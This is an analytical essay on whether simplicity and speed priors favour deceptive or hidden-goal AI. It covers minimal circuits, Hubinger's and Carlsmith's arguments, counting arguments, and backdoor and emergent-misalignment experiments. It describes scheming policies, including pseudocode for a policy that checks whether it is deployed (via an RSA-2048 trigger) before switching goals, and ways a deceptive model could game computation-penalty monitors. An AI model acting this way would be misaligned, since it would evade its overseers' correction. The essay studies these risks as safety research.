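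They expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated false answers or very large errors, and random predictors almost never produce either. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal about consequences. Neither expectation has been proved. C would be large if goal-directed reasoning were an easy way to reach a low loss, since training would then select for it even without rewarding consequences. They reply that a hidden optimiser would still have to depart from the posterior on many safety questions, and the loss penalises those departures. They also suggest testing whether the quantities that steer training, such as gradients, predict which predictors are dangerous among those with equal loss.

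Other researchers have mostly discussed what to build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as one layer that needs independent verification and operational controls. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) is about self-fulfilling forecasts. Several different forecasts may each be correct if announced, and in the Scientist AI design the code around the predictor chooses between them. Neither paper bears on whether the prior favours honest theories.

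That question remains because the 2026 theorem uses the Bayesian posterior as its standard of honesty. Bengio and colleagues say the prior should be broad and neutral, for example by favouring short causal models, and argue that models able to support a difficult harmful plan should be rare in it. They accept that the posterior may include theories about malicious agents. They expect that if such a theory came to dominate, people would discover it by asking for the predictor's explanations, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the theory predicts harm.

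This answer works for an honest theory about a malicious agent. A hidden-goal model is different, because it gives a low probability to the harm that its own false prediction is about to cause. If such models dominated the posterior, a predictor that copied the posterior perfectly would repeat the false prediction. The theorem would not rule this out, because it measures the risk of harm by the posterior's own probabilities.

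## Selecting for the least computation: minimal circuits and learned agents

A short reasoner has a shorter description but needs more computation. A prior that penalizes only computation would penalize the reasoner for that extra computation without favoring it for its short description. Christiano proposed studying this extreme case in *Open question*, a 2018 essay in which he asked whether the smallest circuit for a task can be a daemon, his word for a model with hidden goals. He suspected that "the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve daemons".

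Christiano didn't think the answer mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Neural networks, for example, often reuse parameters in many places. He still thought the question was worth studying, because people have unusually strong intuitions about it and because answering it would probably require concepts that are also needed for harder problems.

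### Why a circuit's size counts computation

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The wires between gates never loop back, so each gate runs once for each input to the circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and the minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that does the task well enough.

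A program can repeat an instruction a million times with a loop that takes a few bits to write. A circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition, so its size measures the amount of computation. However, this measure leaves out calculations that don't depend on the input. If a reasoner would derive the same approximation of physics every time it ran, a circuit can have that approximation built in.

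Each gate adds to the length of a circuit's description. In a circuit of a million gates, each gate takes about 44 bits to specify: 20 for each of its two inputs and 4 for what it computes. The whole circuit may take 44 million bits, and a learner may need about that many bits of evidence to distinguish it from other circuits of the same size. With little data, the minimal circuit is useless. For example, the smallest circuit that matches one day's weather outputs that day's weather every time.

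Size also differs from depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures computation time when gates can work in parallel. A lookup table for 40-bit inputs has about a trillion entries but can be only a few dozen gates deep. Penalising depth alone would therefore favour huge tables, which a penalty on size would discourage.

### Deleting the decision to play along

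Christiano's intuition that a predictor can skip the question of whether to predict well applies directly to circuits. If a model with a hidden goal always concludes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit that omits this reasoning predicts just as well and lacks the step that could lead it to stop doing so.

Part of this is easy to prove. If a gate has the same output on every input the designer uses to judge the circuit, replacing it with a constant saves a gate and leaves the judged outputs unchanged, so the circuit wasn't minimal. For example, suppose a hidden-goal model uses a million gates to predict and 20,000 to decide whether to use the prediction. The decision is "yes" on every judged input, so a circuit of about a million gates does equally well without it. A minimal circuit therefore can't contain a separate trigger for a treacherous turn.

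This supports Cohen's comparison between algorithms A and B, in which B is A plus a turn. But an agent's decision to play along need not pass through a single gate. An agent that compares many predictions by their consequences may compute different values on every input, even if it always chooses the accurate prediction. No gate in it is then constant, so the deletion rule doesn't apply.

Christiano's second intuition for such cases was that the hidden-goal model solves the problem, so it must contain a smaller circuit that does the same. He connected this to *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, where Taylor asked whether a designer could learn what simulated aliens know without relying on what they choose to say. The question about circuits is easier because the smallest circuit must be at least as small as any circuit that extracts the model's knowledge, including those nobody could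 find in practice.

He also saw two obstacles to a proof. The first is that a hidden-goal model's circuit may be cryptographically obfuscated, or scrambled so that no efficient method can separate its parts. A proof then can't consist of an efficient recipe that turns any hidden-goal circuit into a smaller honest one. One reader replied that the recipe doesn't have to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, but obfuscation still rules out the most obvious kind of proof, and the reply contains no alternative.

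The other obstacle is that "daemon" lacks a definition. One proposal was that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimisation than the task needs, but a reader found a counterexample. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose actions include some random noise. The smallest adequate circuit won't memorise the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does. By the proposed definition it would contain a daemon, even though it only predicts the agent's actions without the noise.

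### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His proof treats a task as a set of states with starting probabilities, actions, rules for what follows each action, and rewards. A policy's value on a task is the total reward it can expect. The construction goes as follows:

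1. Take a finite set of k tasks. Let L be the smallest circuit whose average value over these tasks is at least B.
2. Assume that L behaves deceptively in at least one state of one of the tasks, T_bad.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, T\*. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, with labels that keep them distinct.
4. Let T\* begin by choosing one of the original tasks with probability 1/k, then a starting state with that task's own probabilities.
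5. Keep the actions, rewards and rules of each original task, and let no action lead from one task to another.

The value of any policy π on the large task is then its average value on the small ones:

V(π, T\*) = (1/k) · [V(π, T_1) + … + V(π, T_k)]

For example, if a policy has values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88 on three tasks, its value on the combined task is the average, 0.91. A circuit therefore reaches B on T\* exactly when its average over the set reaches B. L is the smallest circuit whose average reaches B, so it is also the smallest circuit that reaches B on T\*. T\* contains the state in which L is deceptive, so the smallest circuit for T\* is deceptive.

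A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception. "Deceptive" could mean "outputs a seven in some state" and every step would still work. The proof also doesn't use Hubinger's description of L as a circuit that searches for a policy and then runs it. The result amounts to the claim that some set of tasks has a smallest circuit that is deceptive on at least one of them if and only if some single task has a smallest circuit that is deceptive. The "if" direction is trivial, because a set can consist of one task.

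Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the description of L makes the assumption in step 2 plausible. The construction therefore doesn't settle Christiano's question of whether the smallest circuit can have a hidden goal. The answer now depends on whether that circuit would learn, and on what its learning would produce.

### Whether the smallest circuit would learn

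Hubinger considered tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", where the examples are part of the input, so nobody can do the learning in advance and build in the result. He thought the smallest circuit for many such tasks would train a model on the examples and then run it. If the training favours simple models and the simplest ones that fit have hidden goals, the circuit will sometimes run one of these. The circuit itself is in a sense aimed at doing the task well, since it searches for a good policy and uses the best it finds.

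The argument depends on the fact that the fastest search need not find the fastest model. Suppose a circuit tests 1,000 candidate models on 100 examples and allows 10,000 gates for each test. The tests take a billion gates, and running the winning model once takes another 10,000. If an easy task needs only 6,000 of these, the model can use the other 4,000 to consider its own goal. The circuit contains those gates anyway, because harder tasks need them. Penalizing the size of the whole circuit therefore does not favor models that avoid this extra thinking.

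Hubinger called the missing property "forwarding the guarantee", meaning that an outer search for small circuits would have to produce circuits that also search only for small circuits. Researchers who looked for a penalty on computation with this property had little success. One toy model ran many programs in turn, a step at a time, but small changes in the settings caused abrupt changes in what it found. Another restricted circuits to trees, in which each gate feeds only one other gate, but trees can't reuse intermediate results and seem too limited for interesting problems.

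The commenter who doubted the premise asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program by hand, not because such a program would be slower. Selecting for the least computation should hard-code the result of any search, just as it hard-codes the answer "yes" in place of a decision about whether to play along. The circuit might identify its task and then apply a built-in policy for it.

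Hubinger replied that a table of built-in answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm takes roughly constant work per problem, so with enough problems the table must become larger. For example, he would be surprised if the fastest general method for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (a bowl-shaped function with no false low points) weren't something like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would fail for unlimited inputs, but still expected the smallest circuit to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

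Hubinger seems right that some tasks require learning from the input, but this learning doesn't have to involve an agent. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function has no goal outside the calculation, and a circuit can classify an image by finding the most similar labelled example. To get a hidden-goal model, the learner has to search a class of models rich enough to include capable agents, and such an agent has to fit the examples at least as well as the alternatives the search considers. Hubinger expected this because he thought simple explanations fit most real data, so a fast learner would have to favour simplicity at least somewhat. His argument therefore depends on whether the simplest good predictor has a hidden goal, which is disputed.

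A penalty on circuit size can also favour general-purpose machinery. Suppose an input never requires more than 80 calculations of type A, 80 of type B, or 100 in total. If each calculation takes a circuit of 1,000 gates, building separate circuits for 80 of each type takes 160,000 gates. If a circuit of 1,300 gates can switch between the two types, 100 copies are enough, and they take only 130,000 gates plus some wiring. The smallest circuit may then consist of parts that can do more than any single input requires. This weakens Cohen's claim that general-purpose machinery always requires extra computation, though it doesn't give the parts a goal.

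### Agents in the data and subgoals in the circuit

Another reader of Christiano's essay proposed a counterexample in which the environment contains an adversary. The designer wants to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games and selects the smallest circuit that does so. The opponent knows that later games will be different. In the training games, it simulates another agent and plays that agent's moves. The simulated agent looks for strategies to which the designer's best reply allows the strongest counterattack. The smallest accurate circuit then contains this agent too, so the designer wins the training games and loses the later ones.

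This shows that a minimal circuit can contain a scheming agent if accurate prediction requires one. But the scheme came from the opponent, and an honest model of the training games would predict the same moves. Selecting for small circuits did not create the danger, though it failed to protect the designer from it.

Wei Dai's example is harder to dismiss. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* describes how natural selection optimises for reproduction but produced humans, who can pursue goals that no longer reliably lead to it. Dai's explanation was that humans lacked the computation to work out from the single goal of reproduction that they should eat and make allies. He suggested that the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans in some range of environments might also pursue useful subgoals directly. It would then keep pursuing them in other environments, where they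 might not help it reproduce.

Here the penalty on computation creates the wrong goal, because pursuing a subgoal takes less reasoning than deriving it. Christiano agreed that this was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. The first pursues subgoals of the task, as in Dai's example, while the second has another goal, such as survival, and does the task as a means to it. His intuition about wasted reasoning plausibly applies only to the second kind. He thought the first kind was much more likely but easier to deal with, because testing in a wider range of situations can expose it. But he noted that people who worry about daemons usually describe them as starting as the first kind and becoming the second as they grow more capable. Wider testing is less useful once a model does well on tests in order to protect its goal.

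### The search for small circuits as the culprit

By 2021 Christiano was reasonably convinced by Hubinger's argument that a minimal circuit can generate deceptive models through internal learning. He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for minimal circuits can itself be responsible for the deception, or whether something else always causes it. In Hubinger's example the cause is the inner search, which favours simple models and penalises their computation too little.

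If the outer search is safe, a designer might get the inner search to use the same method. Christiano imagined a safe search method that is as effective as ordinary training but heavily penalizes some of the computation. A safe outer search finds a model M, which forecasts the distant future by training a model X on some examples and reporting X's forecast. A human evaluator can't check the forecast for years, so until then they can judge it only by how M produced it.

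If M used an unsafe search to find X, an evaluator who understands the danger should trust X's forecast less than one from a model that M found safely. The evaluator's scores would then also reward M for using the safe search, so the designer could pass the guarantee on through the evaluation, without a computation penalty that does so automatically.

The proposal needs a safe search that performs as well as the unsafe one, since otherwise M could perform better by using the unsafe one. It also needs an evaluator who can see and understand how M learns. Christiano said it was totally unclear whether the method could be applied repeatedly, to searches within searches, but he thought this was plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't make researchers give up on penalizing computation.

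### Subagents and safeguards in efficient agents

Twelve days after her post about simulated aliens, Taylor published *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* (2017). In it she doubted that an ideal agent could always learn what its subagents know. She now expected the most efficient agents to contain some daemons and to spend part of their resources defending against them.

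Taylor pictured an agent as a tree of agents. The one at the top has an overall goal and gives subgoals to the agents below it, which divide them among their own subagents. A goal can become corrupted at each level. But she thought some level of defence must be compatible with maximal efficiency. Daemons that take over an agent need defences against their own daemons, or they will lose control in turn. Unless this continues forever, some agent in the sequence has defences that work.

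She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the result can't gather food and would need protection against cancers of its own. Anything that lives like a whale has to use some of its resources to resist cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a special disadvantage.

Better protection could require much more computation because every level may need extra. Taylor's example is a world that spends 10% more on security against nations, each of which spends 10% more on security against cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If the increases multiply, ten levels make everything about 2.6 times as expensive and fifty levels about 117 times. Larger problems may need more levels, so the slowdown might have no fixed limit. One commenter estimated in reply that the overhead might grow with the logarithm of the problem's complexity. The commenter thought this was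 probably manageable in practice but would make it impossible to prove that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one in the limit.

Another commenter doubted that a well-built mind develops sophisticated daemons at all, citing the human visual system, which is a powerful piece of optimisation but never seems to try to take over.

The deletion rule creates a problem for minimal circuits that Taylor's picture doesn't include. Suppose a circuit uses 50,000 gates to check its subagents for treachery and finds none on any input that the designer judges. The check's result is constant, so a smaller circuit without the check does just as well, and the designer will select it. Selecting for the least computation removes unused safeguards for the same reason that it removes unused triggers. If a subagent's treachery doesn't depend on a separate trigger, the minimal circuit may still contain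 the treachery after the check is gone.

### Policies that work out the training goal at runtime

Hubinger's construction concerns circuits that learn while they run. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) instead compares finished policies under a prior that charges for both length and time. It supposes that a trained neural network implements a short program that plans towards a goal, and it sets out three such programs, which in simplified form are:

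```
honest(env):
    goal = stored_training_goal(env)
    return plan(env, goal)

slow_deceptive(env):
    goal = simplest_goal
    return plan(env + outside_world, goal)

fast_deceptive(env):
    if deployed(env):
        goal = simplest_goal
    else:
        goal = stored_training_goal(env)
    return plan(env, goal)
```

The honest policy stores a goal that closely matches what training rewards. The slow deceptive policy stores only the simplest possible goal, so in every episode it has to infer that it must pass training to affect the outside world, and then work out what training rewards. The fast deceptive policy stores both goals and checks which one to use. It could check for something that can't be faked in training, such as whether a solution exists to RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

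The fast deceptive policy is longer than the honest one and also takes more steps, so it loses under any charge on either. The slow deceptive policy is shorter if its goal is simpler, but it needs more computation. With invented costs beyond the shared planner, the comparison looks like this:

| Policy | Extra bits | Extra steps per episode | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
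| Honest | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Slow deceptive | 50 | 100,000 | 1,050 | 3,050 |
| Fast deceptive | 2,150 | 500 | 2,155 | 2,165 |

The slow deceptive policy scores best at the lower value of λ, and the honest policy scores best at the higher one. The two tie when λ is 1,950/100,000, or about 0.02 bits per step. If description length were not counted, the honest policy would always score best, but it would beat the fast deceptive policy by only the 500 steps that the check takes.

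The result therefore depends on whether storing a fact is penalized less than working it out again in every episode. The post's author expected storage to carry the smaller penalty at most reasonable values of λ, because a search for a fact also has to consider several wrong candidates. As rough evidence, the author cited chess programs, where making up for a few years of better heuristics with hardware alone takes an exponential increase in computation. The author admitted that the intuition was vague and asked others for estimates.

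One commenter argued that a capable planner would learn which behavior training rewards anyway while studying its environment, so the slow deceptive policy would need almost no extra computation. The author answered that an honest policy could then save the same 2,000 bits by having the short goal "find out what the overseers want and do it", while a policy that wanted paperclips would also have to work out why it should please the overseers. This answer seems right about computation, but it leaves open which policy is shorter. As the commenter noted, "I want X" may be shorter than a goal that refers to what someone else wants.

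Another objection was that all three programs call the same plan function, as if a general planner could exist before it had a goal. In the critic's view, nobody knows how to train a planner so neatly separated from its goals, and the plan function is already the kind of agent whose origin the argument is supposed to explain. The author thought the argument would be stronger if goals consisted of many heuristics spread through the planner, since a policy that changed goals would need a second set. But this reply doesn't cover an agent that never switches goals, whose single set of heuristics happens to fit training but leads to different behavior later.

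Memory between episodes can eliminate the slow policy's disadvantage. If the policy works out the training goal once, in 100,000 steps, and remembers the answer for 10,000 episodes, the computation averages 10 steps per episode. At λ = 0.03 this is 0.3 bits, so the slow deceptive policy beats the honest one by almost 2,000 bits. The post recommends avoiding such memory for this reason.

A penalty on computation may still produce a preference for simplicity inside the policy, as Hubinger described. If the fastest policy for varied tasks is one that learns within each episode, the penalty applies to the learner as a whole. The learner may then save time by picking the simplest model that fits, even when that model isn't the fastest. The comparison of the three programs doesn't address this, since none of them trains another model.

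Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) discusses a similar argument, proposed by Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra, about a system that answers questions on what a predictor knows. The system could look up the answer in the predictor's model, or it could calculate what a human would believe and report that. Calculating a human's beliefs seems to take far more computation, so a penalty on computation might favour the honest lookup. However, a lookup also requires translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. As the predictor grows, this might eventually take more computation than imitating a human, which takes a roughly fixed amount.

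### Worst-case and average charges

The 2022 post suggests a way to penalize computation time during training. The designer first lets the network run only a few times before each action, then slowly raises this number until the network performs well. If a deceptive policy can do a task within the limit, an honest one should be able to as well, since both must eventually do the task itself.

The limit has to rise in increments small enough to separate the honest policy from the deceptive one. Suppose each run provides a million steps, an honest policy needs 3.2 million, and a deceptive one needs 3.3 million. Three runs are too few for either policy, and four are enough for both. The limit would favour the honest policy only if it fell between 3.2 and 3.3 million steps.

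Even a perfectly chosen limit has a weakness, because it restricts only the most computation a policy can use on any input. Easy tasks leave time to spare. In this invented example, a deceptive policy spends 3,000 extra steps considering its own goal on each of two easy tasks and none on the harder ones:

| Task | Honest policy | Deceptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Easy | 4,000 | 7,000 |
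| Medium | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Maximum | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average | 5,500 | 7,000 |

A penalty on the maximum number of steps is the same for both policies. A penalty on the average is 15 bits larger for the deceptive policy at λ = 0.01, because that policy takes 1,500 more steps on average. It also lowers a policy's weight for any computation that doesn't improve performance in training, wherever the policy uses it.

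Circuit size measures worst-case computation, because a circuit contains all its gates whether or not a particular input needs them. The limit on steps per episode in Cohen's 2019 design also applies to the worst case. Hubinger's argument relies partly on using a worst-case measure, since an inner model can then use the gates that an easy task leaves idle without increasing the circuit's size. Measuring average computation instead would penalize the use of those gates, but it still wouldn't guarantee that the inner search picked the model that used the fewest.

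Penalties on average computation have the opposite weakness, because they hardly count rare deliberation. If a policy spends a million extra steps on one input in a million, the average rises by one step, which adds 0.01 bits at the same λ. A strict limit on the maximum would prevent this if it were too low to allow the extra million steps. A designer could penalize both the average and the maximum, but a policy that runs a short check on every input and plans only after training would be penalized very little under either.

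The case for penalizing average computation also assumes that scheming during training uses computation without improving the policy's score. If thinking about the overseers helps a policy predict what they will reward, part of the reasoning behind a treacherous turn does improve its score. An honest policy might need the same reasoning, in which case the penalty applies to both. Checks for deception would help, because only a deceptive policy has to do extra computation to pass them.

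One proposed way to penalize average computation is to attach an output to every layer of a network and reward it for answering early, so that it uses only as many layers as each input needs. But a model that is already deceptive could deliberately make its early answers worse so that training gives it more layers to use. Another design trains a second model to estimate how much computation each task needs, and a deceptive policy might try to distort the second model's estimates in the same way.

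## Whether trained neural networks have a simplicity or speed prior

Ordinary neural networks are trained without an explicit prior over programs. The designer chooses the network's structure, sets its parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) to random starting values, and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to adjust them in small steps that reduce errors on the training data. Training can still favour some models over others, because a huge number of parameter settings fit the same data and SGD reaches some kinds far more often than others. The arguments about Bayesian agents apply to trained networks only if this tendency, called inductive bias, resembles a penalty on description length or running time.

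### Counting functions and counting parameters

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument about "schemers", models that hide their goals and perform well in training so that they can gain power later. A very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In this sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

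*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. With 19,999 possible sums, nearly all the functions that get those 992 problems right do badly on the rest, yet the network learns to add.

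Neural networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by adding a reward for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, often with parameters close to those of the bad networks. SGD therefore doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence about whether training will produce one, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

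Hubinger and other readers replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters of one bit each, and a function requires particular values for 100 of them. The other 900 can have any values, so 2^900 of the 2^1,000 settings compute this function, a share of 2^(−100). A function that requires 110 particular values has a share of 2^(−110). Choosing parameters at random therefore gives a simplicity prior over functions, even though the network's size is fixed. A rule for addition needs far fewer particular values than a table of arbitrary answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

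This reply works only for counting arguments that weight each goal by its simplicity. The earlier formula for the odds between honest and hidden-goal reasoners weights goals this way, so the example of addition doesn't refute it. But the odds depend on how many bits it takes to specify each goal, and the number of possible goals doesn't determine that.

One reader of the essay pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The network learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. The researchers measured neither description length nor running time. The result suggests that a little extra data can remove a simple wrong goal, but only because that goal led to mistakes in the new levels. A capable schemer would collect the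 coin wherever it was, so the new levels would not remove its hidden goal.

### Fixed computation and reasoning tokens

Belrose and Pope have a more basic objection to using program priors. They argue that deep learning searches for the parameters of a single circuit whose structure, size and running time the designer has already fixed. Because it doesn't search over programs or circuits of different sizes, they consider the universal prior, speed priors and priors over circuits all irrelevant. Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict such priors to algorithms of a fixed size. The network of 1,000 parameters shows how this can work for description length.

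A standard feedforward network passes each input through its layers once and performs the same operations whatever its parameters are. An honest model H and a hidden-goal model G with the same architecture therefore take the same number of steps, so the term λ · (steps(G) − steps(H)) is zero for every λ.

The fixed number of layers instead caps how much computation the model can do. A hidden-goal model has to fit its scheming into the same layers as its predictions. If accurate prediction could use all of them, scheming makes the predictions worse, and the training data are then evidence against the model. If the task leaves some layers unused, scheming in them carries no penalty, just as in the spare gates of a minimal circuit.

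A short program can also become long when it is implemented in a network with a limited number of layers. Like a circuit, a feedforward network has no loops, so it usually needs separate parameters for each repetition of a step. A prior that counts parameter settings will therefore penalise long chains of reasoning to some extent. This should make the compact reasoners that worried Christiano less likely, if they are short only because they use loops.

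Belrose and Pope give two related reasons to expect a bias against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to build. They also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a treacherous turn is a drastic change in behaviour in response to subtle cues. The second reason seems weak, because many honest tasks also require sharp changes. Language models learn, for example, that adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer.

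The first reason is much weaker when a model can reason in text. A reasoning model writes a variable number of tokens before it answers and reads them back as it goes. Each new token takes another pass through the whole network with the same parameters, so the model has a loop with a variable running time. A modest number of parameters can then control a very long calculation. A short, slow reasoner does well under these conditions.

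The designer can also penalize reasoning tokens. If training deducts a small amount of reward for every token, the deduction works like λ, and a model that uses 50 tokens per answer on its own goal scores worse than one that doesn't. Without a deduction, extra tokens don't reduce the reward, up to the maximum length. The deduction still doesn't penalize any scheming that the model can do within the forward passes it needs anyway.

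### Carlsmith's estimates for a trillion-parameter network

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much simplicity and speed would matter for a schemer. He measures simplicity mainly by how many parameters a network uses for an algorithm, because SGD has to work with those parameters. Hubinger instead uses the length of a program that does the same thing, but that length depends on the programming language.

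A schemer could save parameters by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates an upper bound on the saving by considering a goal that involves honesty. He supposes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%.

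Even this is too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to pass training. It can save parameters only on turning a concept it already has into its goal. In a toy picture Carlsmith takes from Hubinger, the goal is a pointer to an entry in a database of concepts. With 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), an average pointer takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

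Schemers are slower because they have to do extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that it should do well in training, and it has to check whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes at least ten steps in a feedforward network that can do fewer than 10,000 in sequence, or about 0.1% of the computation available for getting reward. He doubts that saving 0.0001% of the parameters could outweigh this, and his best guess is that schemers' disadvantage in speed is larger than their advantage in simplicity.

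But the two percentages aren't comparable under a Bayesian prior, where only the absolute difference in length matters. If one parameter corresponds to one bit, a difference of 50 parameters out of a trillion gives odds of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1, in the schemer's favour. The 0.1% of computation doesn't in itself affect the odds, because every model in the network takes the same number of steps.

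Carlsmith's conclusion may still be right, for a different reason. Suppose losing ten steps makes each of the schemer's predictions worse by an average of one millionth of a bit. After 50 million predictions, this loss cancels the schemer's 50-bit advantage in length, and large language models train on trillions of tokens. But if the network has idle layers, the schemer loses no accuracy and keeps its advantage.

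Carlsmith lists several complications. A network might reason about its goal in parallel with its work on the task. A model with memory might decide once to perform well and then reuse the decision, although SGD might fix that decision in place and discard the goal behind it. It is harder for the model to check only once whether the time has come to act on its goal. Reasoning tokens weaken his estimate further. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can do about 10 million steps in sequence, so a ten-step decision that it needs to make only once would take 0.0001% of the total.

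He also thinks both effects may be too small to matter. Training might not optimise hard enough to select for a 0.1% saving in computation, let alone a saving in parameters. The time at which the designer stops training, or the amount of reasoning text a model may write, could easily have more influence.

If SGD strongly favours the simplest goals, a network might acquire a goal that had nothing to do with its training. For example, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this and finds it more plausible that a goal would be related to what mattered in training, but he points out that this would also make the intended goal easier to acquire.

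All these estimates treat the goal as a separate part of the network. Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD produces such a part, because an all-purpose planner with a replaceable goal has to store information that is useless for its current task. They expect SGD to produce a collection of heuristics, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point, though he puts little weight on it. In his example, someone who loves stacking bricks would probably do it better over a million years than someone who only wants the money, because the brick lover's habits and tastes all concern bricks.

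This would help honest models if scheming requires an all-purpose planner, but it doesn't show that honest models are shorter. As Christiano argued about world-models, mixing skills and values makes the difference in length harder to predict, and the difference could favour either side.

### The bias towards simple functions

The best evidence for a simplicity prior comes from networks small enough for researchers to measure their inductive bias directly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a network with ten layers of 40 units that reads seven bits and outputs one. It has 128 possible inputs and can compute any of 2^128 functions. The researchers gave it random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

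They measured a function's complexity, K, in bits, by how short a standard compression method could make the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). This is the form of the simplicity prior, and it arose without any training.

To find out whether this bias explains why networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting some networks with more widely spread parameters. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance. Networks with the normal bias generalised much better than those with the weakened bias when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

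Even the weakened networks were strongly biased toward simple functions. They produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability falls more slowly than 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, complex functions are more likely in total because there are so many more of them.

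Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict the results of training, combining the measured prior with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions matched the main features of what SGD found in 1,000 runs from different starting points. Training a small network thus resembles updating a simplicity prior on data. This is a good answer to the claim that a fixed circuit makes such priors irrelevant, at least for those based on length.

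Mingard and colleagues also trained networks to classify images, using 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, and a weaker bias again led to more errors. They couldn't calculate the Bayesian prediction for networks of this size and had to use a different measure of complexity. They expect large language models to have further biases from the training method.

The study uses compressibility as a proxy for description length and doesn't measure running time. Its compression method detects repeated patterns, but it can't detect that a long output such as the digits of π can come from a short program that runs for a long time. The functions it counts as simple are therefore mostly short to describe and fast to compute. It might count a compact reasoner as complex if the reasoner's predictions take a long calculation. The experiment can't show whether a network would favour such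 a reasoner over a longer, faster predictor, and none of its networks had a goal.

### Experiments with planted goals

Hubinger had largely given up on settling the question by theory. He told Belrose and Pope that finding a prior that reasonably rules out deception seemed out of reach, and he no longer hoped that a prior over circuits might do it. He expected more from experiments. In an early one, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to switch to bad behaviour when a trigger appeared. Anthropic's 2025 study of a hidden objective also began by training the objective into a model.

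Both studies planted the hidden goal, and neither was designed to measure description length or running time. They can show that a network is able to hold a hidden goal, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. For example, Goldstein's networks could be trained to do little better than guess on new examples, but SGD produced this result only when someone rewarded the failure.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

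In other experiments, training a model on a narrow fault produces a broader one. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This matters for a simplicity prior because "behave badly" might be a shorter description than "behave badly when writing code".

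Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a very small change to a network can make it broadly misaligned. They left the original parameters alone and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of parameters. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter's size is therefore an upper limit on the description length that broad misalignment adds to an existing model. The limit is loose, because 10,000 16-bit numbers take 160,000 bits, while the disputes about hidden goals concern differences of perhaps 100 bits.

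Soligo and colleagues followed this up in 2026 by comparing broad misalignment with misalignment confined to one task. They argue that the broad kind is easier to induce, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). If it is easier because it takes a smaller change in the parameters, this suggests that training favours a short general rule over a longer one with exceptions. The preference would still be among changes to a model that already has concepts of good and bad behaviour, not among whole programs.

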